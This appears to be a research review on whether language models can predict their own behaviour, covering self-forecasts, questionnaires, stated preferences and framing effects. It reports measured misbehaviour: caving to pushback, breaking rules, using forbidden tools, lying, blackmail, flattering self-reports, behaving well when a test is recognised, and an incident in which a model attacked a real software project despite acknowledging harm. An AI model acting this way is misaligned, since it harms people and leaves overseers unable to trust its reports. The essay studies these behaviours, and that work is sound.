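Most people who ask a model how it behaves want to know about more than its next word. For example, a company that puts a model on its help desk wants to know how often it will break the refund rules when a customer insists. The company can find out reliably by running many such conversations and counting the violations. Asking the model takes only one short prompt, so an answer that matched the count would save much of that testing. Several groups have checked whether models' answers match what they do.

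### Nine tests and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar made the broadest comparison, using nine tests of behaviour. Five test whether a model under temptation or pressure will abandon a correct answer because the user objects, pick an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer carries more points, assert something it rejects under neutral questioning, use a forbidden tool, or resort to acts such as blackmail. Two use the same simulated airline help desk to count how often the model breaks the airline's rules and how often it hands the customer to a human. The last two measure the model's accuracy on exam questions and whether its decisions about loans, jobs or parole change with the applicant's age, sex and race.

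Each test has several conditions, and each model has one measured rate per condition. The researchers ran six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They counted each frontier model twice, once with reasoning and once without, for a total of twelve models.

The researchers compared 15 forecasting methods, enough that a few would look good by luck. To guard against this, they tuned the prompts on some of the conditions, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the remaining conditions once. Of their 13 expectations, nine held as written, one held in part and three failed.

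Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much noise in the measured rates would limit even a perfect forecaster. They treated each measured rate as the true one, simulated repeat measurements by chance, and checked how well the repeats correlated with each other. If the repeats correlate at 0.64, a perfect forecaster's predictions should correlate with the measured rates at only about √0.64 = 0.8. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the *noise ceiling*, and they dropped results with a ceiling below about 0.71.

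In the pushback test, where each condition is an exam subject, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. It did abandon some, and more in some subjects than in others. In the paper's worked example, it also predicted 0% for a capable AI assistant in general.

When Llama saw the exact exam questions, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.20 with the measured rates at which it gave in. The average rate at which the other models gave in on each subject had a higher correlation with Llama's rates, 0.37, though it uses no input from Llama.

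### What the controls rule out

The table gives the average correlation between forecast and measured rates across all the models and tests.

| Information | Who answers | Whose behaviour they forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model | Its own | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model | Its own | 0.19 |
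| The same measured rates | Claude Sonnet 4 | The model's | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | The model | Its own | 0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | The other models, averaged | Their own | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody | – | 0.53 |

A forecast from a bare description is nearly useless for telling risky situations from safe ones. Random variation can't explain this, because models gave much the same answers when the researchers asked again. Forecasts improve with more information, and someone who read only the rows for models forecasting their own behaviour might conclude that a model given enough detail has moderately good self-knowledge.

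The other rows count against that conclusion. Models that saw the exact items did at least as well when asked about AI agents in general, scoring 0.03 higher than when asked about themselves (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.10). The surrounding text still addressed the model as "you", so it could have imagined its own response and reported that. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the instructions in the third person. In a separate run with these instructions on the six smaller models, forecasts about the model itself scored 0.37 and forecasts about agents in general scored 0.38.

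The 0.35 for other models' answers is slightly weaker evidence against models' ability to predict themselves than it looks, because it comes from averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of their individual errors. The group could therefore predict a model better than the model predicts itself, even if no single member could. It is fairer to compare models one at a time. On average, a model's forecasts about itself had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's behaviour.

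Claude Sonnet 4 may have made better forecasts from the models' records than the models themselves did because it is better at reading records. So the researchers had each of the six smaller models read every model's record, including its own. The forecasts scored 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's, which suggests that the useful information in a record is equally available to other models.

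In the tuning data, models that saw exam questions predicted their own accuracy better than that of other named models (0.41 against 0.21), but this advantage disappeared in the final scoring. The tuning result is also not clear evidence of privileged access, because even when a model was asked about another named model, its forecasts fitted its own results better than the other model's. Reading an exam question seems to prompt the model to attempt it without being asked, and this affects the forecast whichever model is named. Binder and colleagues proposed this kind of self-simulation for single answers.

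The 0.53 in the last row is not a score that self-forecasts ought to beat, since it uses measurements from the very conditions in question. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.72 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For exam accuracy the share is only about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard. A model that can't beat the average there has missed very little. For breaking the airline's rules, the share is about 0.97, so there was plenty to know, and self-reports reached a correlation of just 0.01. (With only seven conditions per model, that figure is rough.)

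After everything that other models' behaviour could predict was removed, item-by-item self-forecasts still had a small correlation (0.12) with the remaining behaviour, mostly from the pushback and demographic tests. This could reflect some self-knowledge or a good reading of the questions that the other models' average doesn't capture, and this method can't separate the two.

### Answers about "you" are more flattering

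Asking a model what "you" would do mostly shifts its forecast up or down. In the six tests where a high rate means misbehaviour, models' forecasts about themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than their forecasts about AI agents in general. The next table shows how far each forecast, made from only a description of the situation, was from the measured rate.

| Behaviour | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general |
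|---|---|---|
| Caving to pushback | −8 points | +5 points |
| Picking a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 | −17 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 |

In the last row, models forecast higher exam accuracy when asked about "you", so the wording shifts forecasts towards whatever makes the model look good, rather than always towards zero. A lower forecast can still be more accurate. Models greatly overestimated how often AI agents in general would pick a wrong answer for points, but their forecasts about themselves were close to the truth.

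Part of the reason may be that "would you?" prompts a model to state its policy. When the researchers compared wordings on the smaller models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly 0, against 49% of answers about agents in general. Describing the misbehaviour more plainly made the problem worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast that it would pick the higher-scoring option 75% of the time, but its forecast fell to 0% when the description made clear that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points. "I would not" is better read as a rule the model has learned to state than as an estimate of how often it will follow that rule.

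Concealment may explain some of the models' poor forecasts, but methods that made admissions easier did not generally produce good ones. The list experiment, which lets a model avoid admitting to any particular act, produced forecasts with an average correlation of 0.00. A prompt written in slang, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, drew informative answers about forbidden tools from Llama 4 Maverick but not from the other models. Blandfort and Pawar concede that they can't fully separate ignorance from misreporting.

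### Larger models and models trained on their own record

On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models' (interval −0.12 to +0.17), which is no clear advantage. With exact items, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the smaller models 0.32. The frontier models' forecasts fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own.

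This is weaker evidence than the comparison between "you" and agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar had hoped to show that any frontier advantage was negligible, but the interval was too wide, so this was one of the three expectations that failed. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give better self-reports (r = 0.48, p ≈ 0.12). A larger set of models might confirm this trend or show none.

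The other obvious remedy is training, which worked for single answers. The researchers fine-tuned each of four open models on records of how much more readily it endorses a statement when doing so means answering "yes" rather than "no". Models differ a lot in this, so knowing how AI assistants generally behave is little help in predicting it. Each training example contained several questions of one kind, a prompt to predict how many of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes", and the measured figure.

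On kinds of question left out of the training, the correlation between Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts and its behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.85. But the forecasts it made after training correlated more strongly, at 0.95, with its behaviour *before* training. The training had shifted its behaviour by about 12 percentage points, so the model had partly learned to describe how it used to behave.

Training a model to forecast its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, and this is hard to avoid because the same weights produce both. If training on the record of model M produces a new model, G(M), then G(M)'s forecasts are accurate only if it still behaves like M. A developer can measure the new model and train again, but that may change the behaviour again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Gemma-4-31B came close to a solution in one round, because its behaviour moved only 5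 points and its forecasts matched the old and new behaviour equally well. Llama's behaviour moved most, by 27 points. Blandfort and Pawar say its forecasts partly described its old behaviour, but their table shows a closer match with the new behaviour (0.93) than with the old (0.74).

The learned skill also stayed narrow. Gemma's self-reports on the demographic test improved by 0.41, but forecasts of Gemma based on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical. The remaining 0.29 might be self-knowledge. For the other three models, the equivalent figure was between 0.07 and 0.14. These gains did not carry over consistently to exam accuracy or caving. The researchers also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues used for single answers. It raised Llama's accuracy on such answers from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its self-reports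 about conduct only went from 0.18 to 0.19.

The study is also limited to nine public tests and low-effort reasoning. In the tests where a model acts over many steps, even the "exact items" show only the opening, so a forecast may be poor because a long interaction is hard to foresee. Some frontier models may also have behaved well because they recognised a test, in which case their measured rates don't show what they would do in real use.

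### Questionnaires

Blandfort and Pawar ask whether a model knows in which situations it is more likely to misbehave. A model might not know this but still know, for example, that it is more cautious than most other models. Questionnaires test this second kind of knowledge, and for a long time researchers used questionnaires written for people, such as the Big Five personality inventory. When models' answers didn't match their behaviour, it was unclear whether the models lacked self-knowledge or the human traits didn't fit them.

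In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) removed this ambiguity by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were very consistent and grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the same traits, and three language models rated all 2,500.

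The people and the model judges broadly agreed on how the models behaved (r = 0.51). The models' descriptions of themselves correlated only weakly with the human ratings, at 0.09 on average (interval −0.07 to 0.18). For guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

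Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40. The human ratings of this trait were so noisy that even a perfect questionnaire could have reached only about 0.56, so 0.40 is a fairly good result. But with 25 models, the interval around it includes zero, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words a model wrote (r = 0.12). The sample is too small to show much about any single trait, and the low average across all five is stronger evidence.

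Contreras also found that checking self-reports against model judges' ratings can mislead. On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so without human raters, researchers would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared how altruistic models said they were with how altruistically they behaved, looking at their scores as well as their rankings. The 24 models rated themselves on 15 statements about altruism, then chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations, three times each. They scored 77.5% for altruism on the questionnaire and chose the generous option 65.6% of the time. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, scoring 89% on the questionnaire but choosing generously 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% and chose generously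 85% of the time.

The two percentages measure different things, so the 12-point gap between them does not establish Andric's claim that models overstate their generosity. The 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, rescaled as (5.65 − 1)/6. A model that rates its agreement with a statement about helping others at 6 out of 7 has not predicted that it will pick the generous option in 83% of cases, particularly when the choice is whether to give away all of $100 or swim out to a drowning stranger. The prompts also told the model that it was advising a friend, so it was recommending generosity to someone else. The format itself can also create or hide a gap, as Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap*.

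The rankings don't depend on the units. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic tended to choose more generously (r = 0.36), but with 24 models the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, which is compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one.

### When the link holds only within one conversation

Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked models about specific intentions. For example, they asked whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it is cautious, as a Big Five questionnaire would. They ran 11 models on four tasks: the card game, resisting social pressure, adjusting stated confidence, and a test of stereotyped associations. For each model, they varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt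 and wording to get about 54 pairs of questionnaire answers and behaviour.

When the questionnaire and the tasks were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted models' behaviour about as well as they predict people's. The average correlation on the first three tasks was 0.40, while the best Big Five traits reached at most 0.07. Kocielnik and colleagues then moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation.

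| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Resisting social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For social pressure, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar from one conversation to the other (r = 0.59), but their behaviour did not (r = −0.02). In the shared conversation, the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour, because a model that had just written that it would stand firm was continuing a text that included that statement. Such a statement is useful for steering a model, but it isn't a forecast, since the behaviour changes when the statement is missing.

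The negative figures for stereotypes are odd but stable. The more strongly a model stated an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Someone who knew this could predict the associations by reversing the self-report. Blandfort and Pawar saw a similar reversal in some models on the pushback test, where the models rated themselves as firmest in the cases where they gave in most.

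Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66), kept a clear positive link between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, the link fell from 0.72 within a conversation to −0.14 across conversations. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent but did not restore the link for any model that had lost it. The separate-conversation test is hard because the two conversations share only the temperature, seed and system prompt, which may produce little lasting variation for a self-report to predict. It is still closer to practice, since people rarely question a model in the same conversation in which it will act.

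### When stated preferences predict behaviour

The best evidence for trusting models' statements concerns their preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), studied these in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They asked five frontier models which recipient they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs of 72 potential donation recipients. The rankings derived from these choices closely matched those the models gave when asked to rank 36 of the recipients directly (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92).

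In separate queries, a simulated user asked for advice on where to donate. The advice followed the models' stated preferences almost perfectly, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. This is not very surprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. Models also often declined to choose for the user, and they declined more often when the pair included entities they ranked low (0.57 to 0.83). This result is more interesting because the preference question didn't mention refusing.

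The link between models' preferences and their behaviour weakened as the task moved further from giving an opinion. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relation. On longer tasks that required tool use, preferences made no detectable difference. The researchers wanted to know whether models might deliberately underperform for causes they dislike, but they note that they did not measure this directly.

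Other work on preferences shows the same drop. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking of outcomes to each of seven models' choices, and the rankings predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind. According to the paper's subtitle, there is nonetheless a gap between those preferences and behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict how the models would play the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model kept for itself.

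The positive results from Slama and colleagues also lack the control that Blandfort and Pawar consider essential. If most models rank the 72 entities similarly, another model's preferences might have predicted the advice just as well. The forecasts would still be useful for anticipating the advice, but they would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

### Predictable to an observer

A model's behaviour can be orderly enough for others to predict even if the model predicts it badly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for such order without asking models about themselves. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with two possible outcomes. For each case, they used 16 separate prompts, three asking how likely the event was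 and 13 asking for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

They then asked whether one hidden number per case, z, could account for all 16. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief, and for each yes-or-no decision they assume:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · log(z / (1 − z))

Here p is the probability that the model says yes, and α and β are the same for every case. The ratio −α/β sets the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β sets how sharply its answer switches there. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, for example, the switch comes at a belief of 20%. The model would order a test 94% of the time if its belief were 50%, and 16% of the time if it were 10%.

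An observer can infer z from some of a model's outputs and use it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They were still good when the observer fitted the formula in two areas and applied it to the third. Weaker models were much less predictable, and some changed their decision at a different level of belief depending on whether the prompt described the decision as a bet or in terms of the costs of error. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of all the other outputs combined.

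A capable model's statements can be a very good guide to what it will do, provided they are about the case rather than about its own behaviour. If the model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30%, an observer can work out that it will recommend a test, without the model forecasting its own recommendation. Similarly, a colleague may know from years of meetings that someone always arrives ten minutes late, even though that person sincerely claims to be punctual. Smolin and Wilder tested single decisions and leave open whether the approach would work over longer tasks.

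In one 2026 case, a model's correct statements about harm did not predict what it did. In July, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project that had nothing to do with the test. AISI later replayed the episode to find out why. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when AISI asked the model whether going ahead would cause harm, it often acknowledged that it would. The model attacked anyway, even when the prompt said that the target was a real person unrelated to the test.

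The model was asked about harm rather than what it would do next, so its answer was not a failed forecast, but anyone who took it as a sign that the model would hold back would have been wrong. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays, a warning about real people before the attack began made the attack much less likely, while the same kind of evidence later on almost never stopped it. By then the model was continuing from its own notes, in which it had treated the plan as sound. A forecast made from a description of the task could not have taken those notes into account, because the model had not yet written them.

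## Experiments on wording, context and offered answers

Some of the gap between models' forecasts and their behaviour comes from how researchers ask the question. A *framing effect* occurs when different wording or answer options change the answer to what is otherwise the same question. Pollsters have studied these effects in people for decades, and models show them too. A reader who sees only that a model put a risk at 30% can't tell whether a slightly different question would have produced 10%.

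### Letting a model decline to choose

Mahajan and colleagues tested how much changing only the answer options affects the gap between models' stated preferences and their choices. For every pair of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, they asked 24 models which should generally take priority. The models then faced 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favoured some of the same values. This produced two rankings of the values for each model, one from its stated priorities and one from its choices.

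When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation between its two rankings was only about 0.2. The researchers then let models answer "equal" or "it depends" when stating their priorities, and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. Discarding answers at random would normally make a ranking noisier, so, as the researchers argue, the forced answers had probably mixed firm preferences with nearly random choices.

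When the dilemmas offered the same two neutral options, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. These models chose the neutral options so often that too few firm choices remained to rank the values. The low correlation is therefore poor evidence that they act against their stated values.

The answer format also affected whether more capable models looked more consistent. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the correlation between capability and consistency was −0.2 when models had to choose and 0.58 when they could decline to state a priority.

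*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 papers that gave language models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and no neutral option. Ten of the papers used prompts designed to make the model choose. When Röttger and colleagues tested ten models without such a prompt, five gave at most one usable answer, and even the most compliant model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the propositions. In 95 of a sample of 100 unusable answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion.

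Forecasts show the same pattern. In one of the prompts they tested, Schoenegger and colleagues told models not to give a forecast if the models thought they couldn't. They report that models declined to answer about 40% of the questions under that prompt and about 2% under the others. Most prompts for forecasts therefore produce some numbers that the model would have withheld if allowed to.

### The order of the options

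The first large studies of option order found that it could affect models' answers more than the question did. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and read the probabilities of the answer letters. The models favoured answers labelled "A". After the researchers averaged over different orders, models without post-training split their answers almost evenly among the options, whatever the question. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could have made GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population.

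People also favour some positions in a list, but what pollsters know about such biases may not be enough to correct models' answers. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in a way that sways people, such as reversed options or an added "don't know". Others differed only by typos or scrambled letters, which don't sway people. No model fully matched the human pattern, and every model's answers shifted significantly in response to some of the typos or scrambled letters.

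Newer models are less affected by the order of the options when they know the answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 openly available models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. It rotated the options so that each one appeared once in every position, and counted the questions on which the model's choice changed. The share of such questions was lower where accuracy was higher (a correlation of −0.95). Within a set, the changes were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. Forecasts are therefore likely to be sensitive to option order, since a model asked about an uncertain event often gives its leading options similar probabilities.

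Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found large effects in ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The study used 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. In one conversation, Huang asked a model whether it approved of an action, and in another whether it opposed the action. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is:

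b = p₊ − p₋

A consistent model scores 0, a model that always answers "yes" scores +1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, so it said "no" to nearly everything. Huang also swapped the order of the two words, and from this attributed −0.70 of the score to the word "no" and −0.21 to its being printed second.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed much better, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model leaned towards affirming whatever it was asked, by 0.42 on the same scale. In the yes-or-no version, an aversion to the word "yes" may have cancelled out this tendency. Written reasoning changed these biases but generally did not remove them, although Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning showed only small ones.

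Other formats worked better. Huang had models rate each action on numerical scales in 24 differently worded versions, and the typical spread between versions was only 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1. Decisions that models wrote in their own words agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). These were moral judgements, but forecasts are probably also more reliable as numbers or free text than as a bare "yes" or "no".

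Order effects can also cancel out in a summary figure. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the answer options moved the main result only from 0.570 to 0.584. This small change suggests that order has little effect on the main result, but individual answers may still have moved in opposite directions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), by contrast, reversing the scale shifted a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

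### Why percentage bands suggest an answer

Some polls offer percentage ranges instead of asking for a number, and a respondent can take the choice of ranges as a hint about which answers are reasonable. Suppose a respondent thinks only that a risk is "moderate" and picks the middle range. The answer is 2–5% if the ranges are 0–1%, 1–2%, 2–5%, 5–10% and over 10%, but 40–60% if the scale is divided into five equal ranges.

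Opper's *What is your p(doom)* polled five models on the probability that superintelligent AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The options were under 1%, 1–10%, 11–25%, 26–50%, 51–75%, 76–90%, 91–99% and over 99%. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 chose 26–50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast chose 1–10%, and none chose 11–25%.

Some explanations relied on the edges of the bands. Claude argued that an estimate below 25% would require too much confidence in solving the technical problem, and one above 50% too much pessimism about institutions. Gemini argued that less than 1% would be too dismissive and more than 10% too gloomy. A model explaining a vote will naturally mention the alternatives, so this is weak evidence that the bands shaped the estimate. But neither answer gives a reason for treating 25% or 10% as a threshold, other than its place in the list of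 options.

Kauk asked 241 models for an open number. The median was 10%, and few answers exceeded 16%. Opper's poll offered bands and got higher votes, but this only suggests that the bands raised the answers, because the two polls also used different models and different wording. Opper's question compares disempowered humans to pet cats and is about superintelligent AI, so a model may assume that someone builds it. Kauk asked about "future AI advances". Opper's result also rests on one vote per model. A proper test would ask the same models the same question, with an open number in some conversations and bands in others.

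### Two forms of the same question

The best evidence on how the form of a question affects forecasts about AI comes from human forecasters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and gave random groups different versions of many questions. One question was when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

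Half the respondents estimated the probability that the event would happen within fixed numbers of years, for example 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away for the fixed-years group and 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities group. The two forms of the question should give the same answer, because someone who gives a 50% chance within 20 years should also answer "20 years" when asked for the 50% point.

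The survey also asked some respondents about all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*. With the fixed-year and fixed-probability forms combined, the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap is odd because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. But only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one. Grace and colleagues don't know which difference produced the gap, so the comparison of fixed years with fixed probabilities is cleaner evidence of a framing effect.

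An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the results for three wordings of a question about catastrophe. Each respondent saw at most one wording.

| Cause of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

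Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general. But the researchers as a group gave it a higher probability. Naming a particular cause may make the outcome easier to imagine.

Much larger effects are possible. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw example odds, such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The survey introduced the new format and the examples together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

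Nobody appears to have repeated these splits on language models. Kauk used only the survey's general wording about catastrophe, verbatim and in English, and recommends varying both the wording and the language. The experiment would be easier with models than with people. Surveys divide respondents into groups because a person who has answered one version will remember it when answering the other, but a model can answer both in separate conversations, so researchers could measure how inconsistent each model is.

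### Prompts, news and accuracy

When events have known outcomes, researchers can check whether a change of wording makes forecasts more accurate, not just different. Schoenegger and colleagues compared their baseline prompt with 37 others. The alternatives included instructions to take a deep breath, to list pros and cons, or to start from the historical frequency of similar events.

In the main analysis, no prompt reliably improved the Brier score. A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.030, and one called Propose-Evaluate-Select worsened it by 0.033. Either change would erase most of the models' small lead over answering 50% every time. In a simpler analysis, asking "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" improved the score by 0.019, and asking models to start from historical frequencies improved it by 0.016.

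The researchers then combined the promising prompts into longer ones and added prompts from earlier studies and from developers' prompt-writing tools. None of these 18 prompts reliably helped the models tested, which included OpenAI's reasoning model o1. One prompt, written by experienced forecasters, takes the model through a series of conditional odds, and it made the score worse by 0.023.

The Bayesian prompt may have worsened scores by making forecasts more extreme. They were on average 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 points for the baseline. More extreme forecasts usually score worse unless the forecaster also knows more about the events.

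Although average accuracy changed little, the forecasts themselves changed more. Across the 18 longer prompts, the average forecast ranged from about 38% to 50% for the same questions. In the first experiment, the change in score on individual questions had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 for most prompts, several times the average change. Rewording a prompt therefore often changed the forecast, but made it worse about as often as better. All these models date from 2024, and current ones may react differently.

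Added information can also make forecasts more or less accurate. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 prediction-market questions, 25 in each of six domains. Each model answered once from the question alone and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question opened. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts, averaged over the four models.

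| Domain | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

News helped in finance and sports and hurt in entertainment and technology. With 25 questions per domain, a 12-point difference is three questions per model, so the pattern for any one domain is uncertain. The gap between geopolitics and finance is much larger, but it may partly reflect how often the answer was "no", which the accuracy figures don't show.

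The written reasoning shows how news can mislead a model. In one case, a model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that such tariffs were likely. In another, the model correctly interpreted "MATS applications" as referring to an academic programme, but snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show led it to answer a different question.

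Karkar and Chopra also attribute the uneven results to "prompt framing", but they used one prompt throughout and varied only the news. An ambiguity in that prompt is a good example of a format effect. They asked for YES or NO and then for a "confidence" between 0 and 1, which they scored as the probability of YES. The answer "NO, 0.85" would therefore be scored as an 85% probability of YES, though it may express 85% confidence in NO.

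The results suggest that this happened. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had been probabilities of YES that matched its answers, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so its Brier score could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The published Brier scores are therefore a poor guide to this model's accuracy, and the share of correct answers is a safer one.

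### Different histories, mostly the same forecast

A model should sometimes change its forecast of an event after reading relevant news. *The Next Big Thing is Me*, an informal experiment, looked at how models respond to context that is only loosely relevant. It asked six models to name humanity's next great leap after they had read a long account of technological progress, such as vaccines and the printing press, an equally long account of disasters, such as Chernobyl and leaded gasoline, or a mixture of the two. None of the accounts mentioned AI.

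Most of the models still tended to name AI. GPT predicted in nearly half its answers that AI agents would become a general infrastructure for thinking. Gemini, the main exception, named AI in barely a fifth of its answers. It otherwise tended to continue the history it had read, predicting self-fertilising crops after the account of progress and degradable plastics after the disasters. Mistral's answers changed from run to run even when the text was nearly identical. The smallest model, Arcee's Trinity, followed whatever it had read.

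GPT's forecast stayed the same, but its supporting evidence changed. After reading about progress, it compared AI to transistors and electrification. After reading about disasters, it compared AI to asbestos and leaded gasoline, which also spread before people understood the harm. The author concludes that the model's answer was fixed in advance and that its examples came from whatever text it had just read.

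The models may have been reasonable to keep their forecast, because a history of vaccines or chemical spills is weak evidence of which technology comes next. Their changing reasons are more concerning. If a model can cite opposite histories in support of the same forecast, its stated reasons are poor evidence of how it reached that forecast. The experiment also lacked a condition in which models read no history, so it doesn't show what they predict by default.

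### A small test plan

A few extra prompts can show whether a model's forecast is more than an effect of the question's format. Each version of the question should be sampled several times from the same model, in separate conversations with the same settings.

1. **Paraphrases.** Write about ten rewordings that a person would treat as the same question, and report the range of answers as well as the average. Tiny changes are worth including. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of 62 propositions across ten near-identical wordings, and *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports similar shifts in preferences, often with no obvious cause.
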